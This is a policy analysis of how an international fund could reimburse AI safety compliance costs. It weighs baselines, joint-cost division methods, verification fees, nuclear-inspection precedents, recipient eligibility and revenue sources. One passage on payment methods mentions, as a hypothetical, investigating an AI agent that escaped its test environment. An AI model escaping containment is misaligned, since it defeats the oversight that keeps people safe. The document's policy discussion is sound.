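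Voluntary policies can change quickly. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that Anthropic downgraded its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 because of competitive pressure. Voss also reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning training run in August after researchers gave its GPT-6 Astra model the top risk rating in the company's policy. If both accounts are right, competition can lower a voluntary baseline, but the baseline can also include a costly pause that no law required.

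A company can change its goals without doing less safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified". In February, the company set a goal of building a system for finding ways around its safeguards that would match the combined work of hundreds of outside participants. It finished in October, ahead of the January 2027 target, and removed the goal from its current list. The fund should not pay to build this system again, but the cost of running it would still belong in the baseline.

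Public plans can help separate additional work from work a developer already intends to do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces that the company will embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic will do this whether or not other developers do, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. If so, a payment for the evaluators would fail the additionality test, while a payment that helped bring about a joint slowdown could pass it.

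Companies that take safety more seriously would then receive less. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI. If this duty makes Anthropic spend more on safety than an ordinary company would, its baseline is higher and it can claim less from the fund. Developers that want money from the fund would therefore have a reason not to disclose what they already intend to do for safety.

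### The penalty for regulating early

Governments face the same problem. Suppose two countries each have a developer like the invented one, which spends $45 million a year in 2026. One country passes a law that raises its developer's spending to $72 million a year from 2027, while the other waits. In 2030 a fund opens and pays both developers to meet the $100 million standard.

| $ million | Early regulator | Late regulator |
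|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of the law, 2027–2029 | 81 | 0 |
| Yearly payment if existing law is the baseline | 28 | 55 |
| Yearly payment if 2026 spending is the baseline | 55 | 55 |

If existing law is the baseline, the late country's developer saves $81 million before the fund opens and then receives $27 million a year more than its competitor. The late country's government can anticipate this, so even discussing a fund could delay new laws. People in every country would have less protection in the meantime. The GEF faced the same problem and tried to solve it with its undefined concept of "environmental reasonableness".

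A fund could instead use spending from before the early law as the baseline, as in the last row. Both developers would then receive $55 million, and the fund's total cost would rise from $83 million to $110 million. The extra $27 million would pay for work that the early country already required, but it would also remove the late country's reason to wait. The value of removing it depends on how many governments would otherwise wait.

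The fund should announce a reference date that has already passed, so that nobody can prepare for it as countries could for the HFC baseline years. But if the date is very old, the fund will count growth in safety spending that would have happened anyway as growth it caused.

The Multilateral Fund mostly avoided this problem because the treaty itself required countries to give up the chemicals, and the Fund does not deduct the cost of meeting treaty obligations from a country's claim. An AI fund, however, would start after the EU and three American states had already legislated.

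A legal baseline could also reward deregulation. CSIS reports that a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House has also proposed a light national law that would override them. If Congress replaced SB 53 with a weaker rule, Californian developers' legal baseline would fall and the payments they receive would rise, even if they changed nothing.

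### Why a developer buys too little security

Even a perfect record of past spending would not show how to divide joint costs, meaning spending that benefits both the developer and the public. A developer protects its weights partly for its own sake, but if a thief uses stolen weights to attack a hospital, most of the loss falls on other people. IAPS argues that private firms are likely to underinvest in security because they do not bear all the harm from a breach, including harm to national security and to competitors.

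A simple example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that a theft would cost the developer $400 million and everyone else $1.6 billion. The developer can choose among three levels of security, and adds its yearly spending to the average loss it can expect:

developer's total cost = spending + chance of theft × $400 million

| Security | Yearly spending ($ million) | Chance of theft per year (%) | Total cost to the developer ($ million) | Total cost to everyone ($ million) |
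|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 15 | 70 | 310 |
| Good | 30 | 8 | 62 | 190 |
| Strong | 60 | 4 | 76 | 140 |

The last column uses the full loss of $2 billion. Good security minimises the developer's own cost, but the world would be better off with strong security. The incremental cost of moving from good to strong security is $30 million. The move would also reduce the developer's own expected losses by $16 million, so any payment above $14 million would be enough to persuade it. A fund that knew these figures could save more than half of the $30 million, but the developer has a strong incentive to hide them.

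Liability law could close the gap without a fund. If victims could recover half their losses, a theft would cost the developer $1.2 billion. The developer's total cost would then be $190 million with basic security, $126 million with good security and $108 million with strong security, so it would choose strong security at its own expense. But the victims of a major theft may be in many countries, and a court may be unable to trace their losses to the stolen model.

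IAPS bases its claim on economic reasoning and does not measure how much companies spend on security. It also notes that foreign attackers often break into even high-security government systems. A breach alone is therefore poor evidence that a company spent too little, so the fund could not use the number of breaches to estimate the gap.

### Three ways to divide a joint cost

The same figures can be used to divide the $60 million security bill between the developer and the public. Suppose that:

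- protecting only the developer's commercial interests would cost $30 million;
- protecting only the public from a dangerous theft would cost $50 million;
- one system that does both costs $60 million.

Two separate systems would cost $80 million, so sharing one saves $20 million. The three methods differ in who gets this saving.

The incremental method charges the public only for what its protection adds to the system that the developer would have bought anyway. The stand-alone method charges the public what its protection would cost by itself, and the developer pays the rest. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is an average over every order in which the parties could join. If the public joins second, it adds $60 million − $30 million = $30 million. If it joins first, it adds the full $50 million. The average is:

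public share = ½ × ($30 million + $50 million) = $40 million

| Method | Public pays ($ million) | Developer pays ($ million) | Who gets the $20 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | 30 | 30 | The public |
| Shapley value | 40 | 20 | Each gets half |
| Stand-alone | 50 | 10 | The developer |

The incremental method fits the definition that both environmental funds adopted. If the developer would have spent $30 million anyway, it would receive $10 million or $20 million under the other methods for protection it would have bought without the payment. A developer could reasonably object that it is unfair for the public to share its system and keep the whole saving, but the extra payment would still not buy any more security.

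The Shapley value has a practical advantage when the baseline is doubtful. If the developer falsely claims that its own interests justify only $20 million of security, its payment rises by $10 million under the incremental method and $5 million under the Shapley value, and does not rise under the stand-alone method. However, the other two methods, unlike the incremental method, also use the cost of protecting only the public, which the developer can exaggerate. It gains half of any exaggeration under the Shapley value and all of it under the stand-alone method. The fund should therefore consider which of the two hypothetical costs it can check more easily. There are at least some invoices for the developer's own security spending, but nobody has ever built a data centre to protect only the public, so there are no records of what that would cost.

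The Shapley value also depends on how many parties the fund recognises. Suppose that the developer's home country and the rest of the world both need the same $50 million protection, and that providing it for one also covers the other. Averaging over the six orders in which the three parties can be added, the fund would assign $16.7 million to the developer and $21.7 million to each of the other two. Counting the public as two parties instead of one therefore reduces the developer's share by $3.3 million, even though the system is the same.

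Evaluations can be joint costs too. A test may show that a model can break into computer networks, and the developer may use the same result to sell a tool that finds software flaws. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, the developer gives up little by committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless the safety work also makes models more capable.

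Gan's model also complicates pricing, because extra computing for safety can come from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then takes longer. Which source is cheaper depends on how much customers would gain from better models. A fund might see the same number of chip-hours in both cases, although the developer gave up different things.

### What the accounts show

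As of December 2026, outsiders have only partial figures on what AI developers spend. Epoch AI divides spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, into research computing, other computing, staff and everything else. This breakdown has no category for safety, and Epoch AI could not separate out staff costs for Anthropic.

The most direct figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute during 13–20 July, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week may not represent the whole year, and the figure measures computing rather than spending. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure its total safety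 effort.

Six per cent could still be a lot of money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training of models it released. Six per cent of the $5 billion is about $300 million. This figure applies one company's percentage to another company's budget from two years earlier, so it shows only the possible scale.

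Some outsiders who cannot see companies' accounts count publications instead. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares companies by the share of their published research that concerns safety. This can show what companies choose to publish, but it is a poor basis for a payment because a paper may take two people a week or fifty people a year, and spending on guards and incident staff usually produces no papers.

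*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules for measuring what a model costs to develop. The rules are meant to help regulators decide which models are large enough to regulate, but a fund would face many of the same questions about which costs to count. Under the rules, a developer would count every technical cost of a project, including failed experiments and the training of other models used to teach the final one. The paper cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose reported direct development cost of less than $6 million left out the cost of a stronger model that helped to train it.

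Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, provided it does not also make the model more capable. Their examples include tests for national security risks and training a model to refuse criminal requests. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor could check. Where exact figures were unavailable, it could use reasonable, documented estimates.

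A fund could use this exemption as a list of costs it might reimburse in full. Work that also improved the product would not qualify, so the fund would have to split its cost between safety and product improvement or refuse to reimburse it. The proposal would cover only a small part of the hypothetical developer's costs, though, because its definition of development excludes human labour, operations and hardware purchases. It would leave out most of the $60 million for security and $20 million for monitoring, as well as the pay of the people who design the evaluations.

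A developer can gain under either a size threshold or a fund by labelling ordinary research as safety work. The label reduces the costs counted towards the threshold and increases the payment the developer receives from the fund. But in the year that sets the fund's baseline, the developer gains by recording as little safety spending as possible. The fund would therefore need to use the same definition of safety spending before and after the agreement. If $8 million of testing counted as product development in the baseline year and as safety afterwards, the fund would pay the developer $8 million a year for testing it was already doing.

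The safety spending figures that companies published before anyone offered them money may be useful as a baseline. A company that wants to appear responsible has little reason to understate its safety work and may overstate it, so the fund would be more likely to pay too little than too much if it used these figures.

### What an auditor may see

The records needed to check these costs are often confidential. CSIS notes that companies can publish their safety frameworks in redacted or summarised form to protect commercial information. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that RAISE exempts companies' incident reports from the state's public records law. An international fund might therefore have to pay for monitoring without being able to read the resulting reports.

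Some of this secrecy is justified. A thief could learn from an itemised security bill which alarms a data centre has and which it lacks. IAPS names China and Russia as likely attackers, and either country could have a seat on an international fund's committee. An auditor could examine the bill in private and give the committee only a total, but the members would have to trust a figure they could not check.

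The embedded evaluators that Anthropic plans to host would have much better access, so they could confirm whether a test took place and how much computing it used. But they would need payroll records and some knowledge of accounting to divide an engineer's salary between safety and product work.

A government can also prevent foreign auditors from testing a model. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the United States issued an export control directive that blocked non-citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. If a similar order were in force when an international fund sent its auditors, most of them could not rerun the tests to check the developer's claim.

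## Who should pay, and who should be paid?

Most of the companies that have these safety duties can afford them. In 2025 the top AI companies were each spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year on buildings and equipment, according to Tech Policy Press. The hypothetical developer's safety bill of $100 million would be about 0.5 per cent of the lower figure. A fund that paid rich companies to test their own products would be much harder to defend than the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries.

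This objection holds for most frontier developers. But the same rules can create costs for small developers, governments that have to supervise a data centre, and countries that want to test foreign models themselves. A government may also refuse to accept the rules unless it gets something in return.

### Making developers pay for verification

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* argues that developers should pay for independent checks because they create the risk and profit from it. It also draws on the economics of accidents to argue that a company knows more than anyone else about its product's dangers but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. Most of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations in the evaluation field, which would gain from compulsory fees, but this doesn't affect whether the argument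 is sound.

A company that pays for its own evaluation may try to choose a lenient evaluator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The paper therefore proposes that a public body decide which evaluators are qualified, and that a separate fund administrator collect the developers' fees, assign an evaluator to each job and pay it. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest, but could not pick its own. The administrator would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, and never for a favourable result or for the number of failures they found.

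Several existing schemes already make companies pay for oversight:

| Scheme | Who pays | Who controls the review or the money |
|---|---|---|
| US oversight of company auditors | Companies and brokers, through a compulsory fee | An independent non-profit regulator |
| US drug approval | Drug companies, through fees since 1992 | The Food and Drug Administration |
| "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer |
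| International Accord on garment factory safety | Brands that sign up, on a sliding scale | A shared secretariat |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, which first put $130 million into a trust | The trust |

The drug fees are the closest match. A drug company pays for its own clinical trials and pays the regulator a fee to review the results. An AI developer would likewise pay for its own evaluations and for someone else to check them. The developer could pass the fee on to its customers, which is consistent with the polluter-pays principle.

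The American fees work because Congress made them compulsory, while Meta's trust and the garment accord depend on companies' goodwill. AI law has both voluntary and compulsory elements. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators earn an official designation, but it does not require any developer to hire one, so a fund that charged developers for required evaluations could collect very little there. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require assessments every six months.

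A large market can also charge foreign developers. If the European Union made every frontier developer that sells there pay for verification, an American or Chinese company would have to pay or give up its European customers. This would cover much of the cost without an international fund. A small country has much less leverage. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that at a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, an interviewer asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and she said yes. Barbados could pass a law requiring this, but it might struggle to collect from a company with no property there.

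### The AI Assessment Fund

In a 2025 Tech Policy Press article, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund. Frontier companies would contribute perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, and the fund would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent non-profit would run it, and evaluators would have to rotate off a company after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial funding.

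At 2025 spending levels, each top company would contribute between about $10 million and $50 million a year, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. At the unit price of $76,500 worked out earlier, $10 million would pay for about 130 suites of automated hacking tests. Security hardening costs far more. Even $50 million would cover only just over a third of the $135 million a year that the strictest protection added to the cost of one new 100-megawatt site in the earlier example.

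Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the fee. A developer that rents its chips from a cloud company may have little capital spending, so it could train a dangerous model and pay almost nothing. A fee on all spending on computing, rented or owned, would be fairer. Because contributions would be voluntary, a company could also stop paying after a bad report from evaluators. The fee would have to become compulsory before evaluators could safely depend on it.

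### The rule for nuclear inspections

In arms control, too, inspected parties pay their own costs by default. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Paragraph 15 of INFCIRC/153, the model for its agreements with states under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, requires each side to bear its own expenses. A state pays for its records, its staff and its preparations for inspections.

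The paragraph makes an exception for "extraordinary expenses" that a specific request from the IAEA causes a state or a company there. The agency reimburses these if it agreed to in advance. It also pays for any extra measurements or samples that its inspectors ask for.

An AI fund could copy this exception fairly easily. Suppose inspectors ask the owner of a 100-megawatt data centre to idle a tenth of its chips for three days so they can check for tampering. If the whole site costs $850 million a year, the idle chips cost about $700,000. The fund and the owner could agree on that figure before the inspection. They would not have to guess what the owner would otherwise have spent on safety, because the inspectors' request caused the cost.

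The rule avoids most disputes over baselines by leaving most costs with whoever incurs them. This is reasonable for a rich state or company, but it would give a poor country almost no help with the staff it needs to keep records and receive inspectors. Nuclear inspections were also part of a wider bargain that promised access to civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar bargain for AI. An international agency would monitor safety rules and share research and benefits, and countries without certified rules for frontier AI could not import the most advanced chips.

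### Who has a duty in the first place

Safety rules usually apply only to developers that use more than a set amount of computing in training, so only those developers have compliance costs. Belfield defends such thresholds because they exempt small developers. Frontier training is so expensive that he expects international rules to focus on the five to ten biggest companies, whose compliance costs would be a small fraction of their development spending. In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own large general models. A fund for compliance costs could therefore have ten possible claimants or 45, depending on which developers the rules cover.

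A start-up in Nairobi that adapts someone else's model will probably fall below every frontier threshold, so it would have no frontier duty and no incremental cost to claim. Belfield expects the thresholds to rise so that they continue to cover only a few systems, which would keep most developers in poorer countries outside the rules.

However, computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less of it, and Belfield acknowledges that large advances like this would weaken the whole approach. If governments responded by lowering the thresholds, or by testing for dangerous capabilities directly, the rules would cover many smaller developers. These developers would find the cost harder to bear, which would strengthen the case for a fund.

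The fund could also affect which developers cross the threshold. If the duties cost a small developer $1 million and the fund paid a fixed $1.2 million, a developer just below the threshold could gain $200,000 by training a slightly larger model. If the fund paid $800,000, crossing the threshold would still cost the developer $200,000.

### Smaller developers, data-centre hosts and testing institutes

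Some developers in poorer countries may still train models large enough to come under a frontier rule. The case for paying them resembles the case for paying refrigerator factories in developing countries through the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund. They have less money, they did little to create the problem, and an expensive rule could drive them out of the market and leave it to foreign competitors. Before paying a developer, the AI fund should check who owns it, as the Multilateral Fund does. If a large American company holds 80 per cent of the shares, a full grant would mostly benefit that company's shareholders.

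A state that hosts a data centre has a weaker claim. The owner, often a foreign company, pays for the walls, guards and special chips, while the state collects taxes and gains some jobs. The state's own extra costs would be for supervision, such as training inspectors or checking reports on how the owner uses its chips. A fund could pay these costs for a poor host. It would have little reason to pay them for the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, although both are Article 5 countries under the Montreal Protocol.

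New national testing institutes have the best claim to funding. Many countries cannot test models developed abroad, or respond well when something goes wrong. High-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to a World Bank report cited in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Models can also be less safe in languages that their developers rarely test, so an institute in Barbados or Senegal might find a failure that an evaluator in London would miss.

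The baseline for such an institute is also easier to believe, because a government with no testing staff and no budget for them would probably have spent close to nothing without the fund. The Multilateral Fund set a precedent with its grants for the government offices that run each country's ozone programme.

The cost of an institute could vary widely. In 2024 the British institute had a budget of about $132 million and its American counterpart $10 million, according to Curl. The Multilateral Fund's new contributions for 2027–2029 average $120 million a year, enough to pay for 12 institutes of the American size. Wages are lower in many countries, so the money might go further. But a developer could still refuse to give a new institute more than public access to its model, and the institute's testers could not then do some of the most important tests. The fund should probably arrange the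 access they need before it funds the institute.

### Publishers of open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) recommends shared models for countries with few resources, because local developers can adapt them for less than it costs to build their own. South Centre (2026), an organisation of developing countries, also wants governments to promote open-source AI. These are arguments for helping publishers pay for safety work on such models, since publishers bear the cost of testing and many of the people who benefit pay them nothing.

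But nobody can recall published weights, so a mistake can do more lasting harm than one in a model the developer can switch off. Some publishers, such as Meta, are also very rich. A fund could limit its help to publishers below a certain revenue and pay only for tests done before release.

The payment should be the same whether or not the developer then releases the model. Suppose a test costs $300,000 and shows that the model could help someone make a weapon. If the fund paid only for released models, the developer would lose $300,000 by keeping the weights private, which would give it a reason to release the dangerous model or avoid the test.

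### Paying a rival power

The case for paying a rival government rests on the payer's own safety, not the rival's need. If two countries lead in AI and only one accepts safety rules, an accident or theft in the other could still harm everyone. China and India joined the ozone treaty only after its parties had agreed to help pay for compliance. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States spent money on dismantling missiles and guarding nuclear material in Russia, a nuclear rival, because it expected this to make the United States safer.

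Reimbursing costs would work only if those costs were the main obstacle. Suppose the rules would cost the rival's developers $100 million a year, and its government believes they would also delay its best model by three months, which it counts as a $5 billion loss. The fund could reimburse all $100 million and still cover only about 2 per cent of what the government thinks it would lose. A promise that the other side would accept the same delay might be worth much more to the government than the money.

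The donors would also worry that a grant could help the rival train a larger model. If the grant paid for a security system that the rival had already planned to buy, the rival could spend the money it saved on training. The fund could reduce this risk by paying for joint inspections or testing equipment, which the rival would be less likely to buy for itself.

Access to chips could be a stronger incentive than cash. Belfield's proposal would work somewhat like the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members. The threat of losing access has less force against a country that already faces export controls, but the offer of regaining it could be valuable. But the chips would also help that country build more capable models, so a donor that fears a rival's progress may prefer to send money.

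### Would China be eligible?

China shows how hard it would be to agree on a list of recipients. Under the Montreal Protocol it is an Article 5 country, so it may receive money and need not contribute. The treaty gave this status to developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person per year of the main chemicals it first controlled. A country of a billion people could use almost 300,000 tonnes a year and still qualify. A similar test based on computing per person could make a populous country eligible even if it had some of the world's largest training sites.

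Other tests lead to a different answer. The United Nations report on financing sorts countries into five tiers of AI development. Those in the top tier develop their own large models, have substantial computing power and "may not need foundational support". China fits this description. It also pays about a fifth of the UN's regular budget, second only to the United States.

China could reasonably argue that it is still a developing country, that it is treated as one under the ozone treaty, and that richer countries built the first frontier models. A donor could answer that China's leading developers compete directly with the donor's own companies, and that a grant would help them compete. Both positions can be consistent with the ozone treaty, because few people in 1990 would have called China one of the two leading powers in refrigeration technology.

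The fund could avoid part of this argument by accepting only developers with yearly revenue below $500 million, the threshold California uses for its stricter duties. This would exclude the largest Chinese companies but admit small American ones, which donors might not want to support. Also requiring developers to be based in a listed country would exclude the American ones, but the parties would again be arguing about the list.

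China could also both contribute and receive, as it does at the GEF. It might pay into the general budget while its government accepted money for joint inspections. This arrangement would be easier to defend than a grant to a large Chinese developer, and it would give China a say in the fund's rules without having to present itself as poor.

### Where the money could come from

International organisations rely mainly on compulsory contributions from their members, voluntary gifts and fees for their services. Curl argues that an AI organisation should be able to do its main work even if every voluntary donor withdrew. The World Health Organization gets more than 75 per cent of its budget from voluntary contributions, and critics say this makes it too wary of offending donors. An organisation that had to publish bad news about an American or Chinese model would face the same pressure.

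The choice of scale determines which governments pay. Under the UN's current scale, a fund with a $120 million annual budget would charge the United States about $26 million and China about $24 million. If the fund exempted Article 5 countries, as the Multilateral Fund does, China would owe nothing and the other members would cover its share.

Contributions could instead depend on a country's part in the industry. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, charges its members according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets. Panama and Liberia are among its largest contributors because many foreign owners register ships there. An AI fund that charged by the amount of computing in each country would similarly charge a lot to a state that hosts data centres for foreign developers. The state could recover the money by charging the data centres.

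Large contributors usually want a large share of the votes. In *Financing the AI Triad*, Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026) compare nine international funds, including the GEF, and recommend that no contributor hold more than 20 per cent of the votes. They also suggest budgets that last three to five years and a reserve equal to a year of planned payments. They present these as ideas to test, since funds for AI are too new to have a track record. Even with the limit, two rivals could each hold 20 per cent of the votes and block each other's proposals.

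Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggests raising money by selling permits for large training runs. A regulator would limit the total computing for such runs and auction the permits, which developers could then trade. The number a developer needs would depend on an independent evaluation of its risk:

permits needed = computing used × risk multiplier

Suppose one permit covers 10²⁴ operations and costs $1 million. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs 100 permits at a multiplier of 1. A developer with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5 would pay $150 million, while one with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would pay $80 million. The stronger safeguards would save $70 million in permits, so many developers would adopt them without a grant. An international fund that reimbursed developers for safeguards would often pay for work that the permit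 system had already made profitable.

The saving would also put great pressure on the evaluators, since one favourable judgement could be worth tens of millions of dollars. Christoph acknowledges other problems, including developers that split a training run to stay below the limit. Auction income can also fall suddenly, and a testing institute can't hire and dismiss staff each time the permit price changes. The European Union's carbon market initially issued too many permits and their price crashed, although the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47 per cent.

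The following examples illustrate what each source might raise. The figures of 45 developers and a $200,000 charge come from Curl, and the spending and permit figures are assumptions.

| Source | Example | Income ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Audit charges | $200,000 from each of 45 developers | 9 |
| State contributions | The Multilateral Fund's average new money for 2027–2029 | 120 |
| Levy on capital spending | 0.05 per cent from five companies that each spend $60 billion | 150 |
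| Permit auction | 500 permits at $1 million each | 500 |

Audit charges might pay for routine tests but could not also support a dozen institutes. State contributions or a levy could support the institutes. Only the auction would raise enough to pay for security at several large sites, but the companies that own those sites would have the weakest claim to the money.

A levy on developers would suit verification best, because it charges the companies that make verification necessary and is fairly predictable. But a government has to collect it, and a developer in a country outside the agreement would pay nothing unless it sold its model in a member's market. State contributions could fill this gap and pay for institutes in countries with no frontier developer.

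### The proposed Global Fund for AI

The UN has proposed a fund with a different purpose. In July 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres sent governments a report on financing that describes a Global Fund for AI. The fund would give the least prepared countries a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national AI strategy. It would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help a group of countries over two to four years.

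This plan does not reimburse developers for the cost of complying with safety rules. A national testing institute might qualify, since the report proposes using the money to help governments write sound regulations and experiment safely with AI. But the payment would depend on what a country lacks rather than on the incremental cost of compliance.

Contributions would be voluntary and come mainly from governments and charities. The report also suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would require $2 trillion in transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower one. A charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health organisation Unitaid since 2006, but several governments made that charge compulsory for passengers, so it is only limited evidence of how much companies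 would donate.

The fund remained a proposal in late 2026. The United Nations' progress page for the plan, *Objective 5.9*, lists the 2025 report as submitted. In February 2026 Guterres called for $3 billion, which he said was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's yearly revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*. In July he promised to "shortly submit" recommendations to the General Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

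*A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the fund among the initiatives that Guterres had "announced" and that the next secretary-general will inherit in January 2027. Announcing the fund does not mean it has a budget, and in late November allAfrica still described it as something Guterres "has proposed". Other large promises give reason for caution. In 2025 an African summit resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund, but the UN report warned that several announcements of this kind did not identify where the money would come from.

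### What governments agreed in November 2026

At the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The proposal includes common approaches to testing, independent oversight of advanced models, and "support so that every country can put them into practice". This support is the closest the proposal comes to finance, but Guterres did not specify an amount, a contributor or a rule for payment. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation, so it would not oblige anyone to contribute.

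The summit also called on governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants suggested regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. An institute could use them to test models, but they would be just as useful for ordinary research or business. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the next day that accountability must reach the companies that build AI systems. He did not propose a charge on them.

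By the time of the summit, 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders supported the Paris Call, which France had launched earlier that month. The Next Web's account mentions outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no fund or reimbursement. In a video message to Barbados, President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles before entering a market. Like the ozone treaty's trade ban, this would penalize staying out but would not pay anyone to join.

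## How could a fund for AI safety costs be designed?

An AI safety fund would probably need several payment methods. A fixed price suits a standard evaluation, but reimbursing the actual cost is easier for an unusual inspection. The fund could pay a limited share of the cost of expensive security equipment, and a new testing institute may need a grant that covers its whole budget. The fund could also hire evaluators itself, as two published proposals recommend.

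### Five ways to pay

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* and the proposed AI Assessment Fund described by Tech Policy Press cover only evaluations. The other methods in the table come from research grants, telephone surveillance laws and the environmental funds, and their use for AI is speculative.

| Payment method | What the fund must measure | How someone could game it | Most suitable duty |
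|---|---|---|---|
| Audited actual cost | Invoices, working hours and the baseline | Choosing an expensive set-up, relabelling other work | One-off inspections and investigations |
| Fixed unit price | Whether the work met the specification | Doing the least that passes | Standard evaluations |
| Capped share of capital cost | Prices and installation dates of listed items | Adding items that mainly help the business | Security hardening |
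| Full cost of a new public institution | The institution's budget and what the government spent before | Moving existing staff into it | National evaluation and supervision |
| Direct purchase by the fund | Whether the service works and developers use it | Overcharging by suppliers | Outside evaluations, shared monitoring tools |

Reimbursing a company's actual costs requires the most access to its records. The US government once had a fund of this kind for telephone companies. Its regulations, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces, let officials inspect a company's plants and examine its cost records until three years after the last payment.

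The European Commission wants to move away from this method. From 2028, it would make lump sums and similar fixed payments the standard for EU research grants and reimburse actual costs only in limited cases. The European Court of Auditors' *Opinion 02/2026* (2026) notes that error rates in research spending have stayed high despite earlier attempts to simplify the rules. Euronews (2026) reports that the auditors consider research particularly exposed to overcompensation.

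But the auditors also warned in 2006 that lump sums work for clearly defined projects and cause difficulties when the work is late, incomplete or replaced by something else. Lump sums would therefore suit a set of 78 hacking tests better than an investigation into why an AI agent escaped from its test environment, because nobody knows at the start of such an investigation what the investigators will need to examine.

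When telecoms companies in Britain must keep records of their customers' communications, the government can contribute to the cost. Under the Home Office's *Communications Data Code of Practice*, the government must agree to any contribution before the work begins, and the legal notice that imposes the duty also sets the level of the contribution. The government may then audit the company before paying. An AI fund that approved test plans in advance could reject a needlessly expensive set-up before anyone had spent money on it.

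For security hardening, the fund could pay a share of the extra capital cost up to a limit:

payment = min(sK, L)

The fund would pay a share s of the cost K of eligible equipment and building work, up to a limit L. The highly secure data centre in the earlier example had extra capital costs of $500 million. A 30 per cent share of that would be $150 million, but with a limit of $100 million the fund would pay $100 million and the owner $400 million, so the owner would still look for cheap suppliers. Even with the limit, this one payment would use five-sixths of a yearly budget of $120 million. The fund would also need a cut-off date for retrofits.

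When the fund pays for a new institute, it mainly needs to check that the government does not cut its own spending in response. If a government moves testers who already cost it $1 million a year into an institute with a $10 million budget, a grant that covers the whole budget adds only $9 million of testing.

An institute also needs enough permanent staff to keep up with new models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a US framework that would require a government evaluation before each release. If the evaluators missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so the rule would have little force without enough staff. The paper adds that, with only about five frontier developers, government evaluations could be faster and more independent than those from a new private market.

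### When the FBI bought the software

A fund that buys a service directly does not have to pay the company with the compliance duty, but it can still overpay the supplier, as may have happened with American wiretaps.

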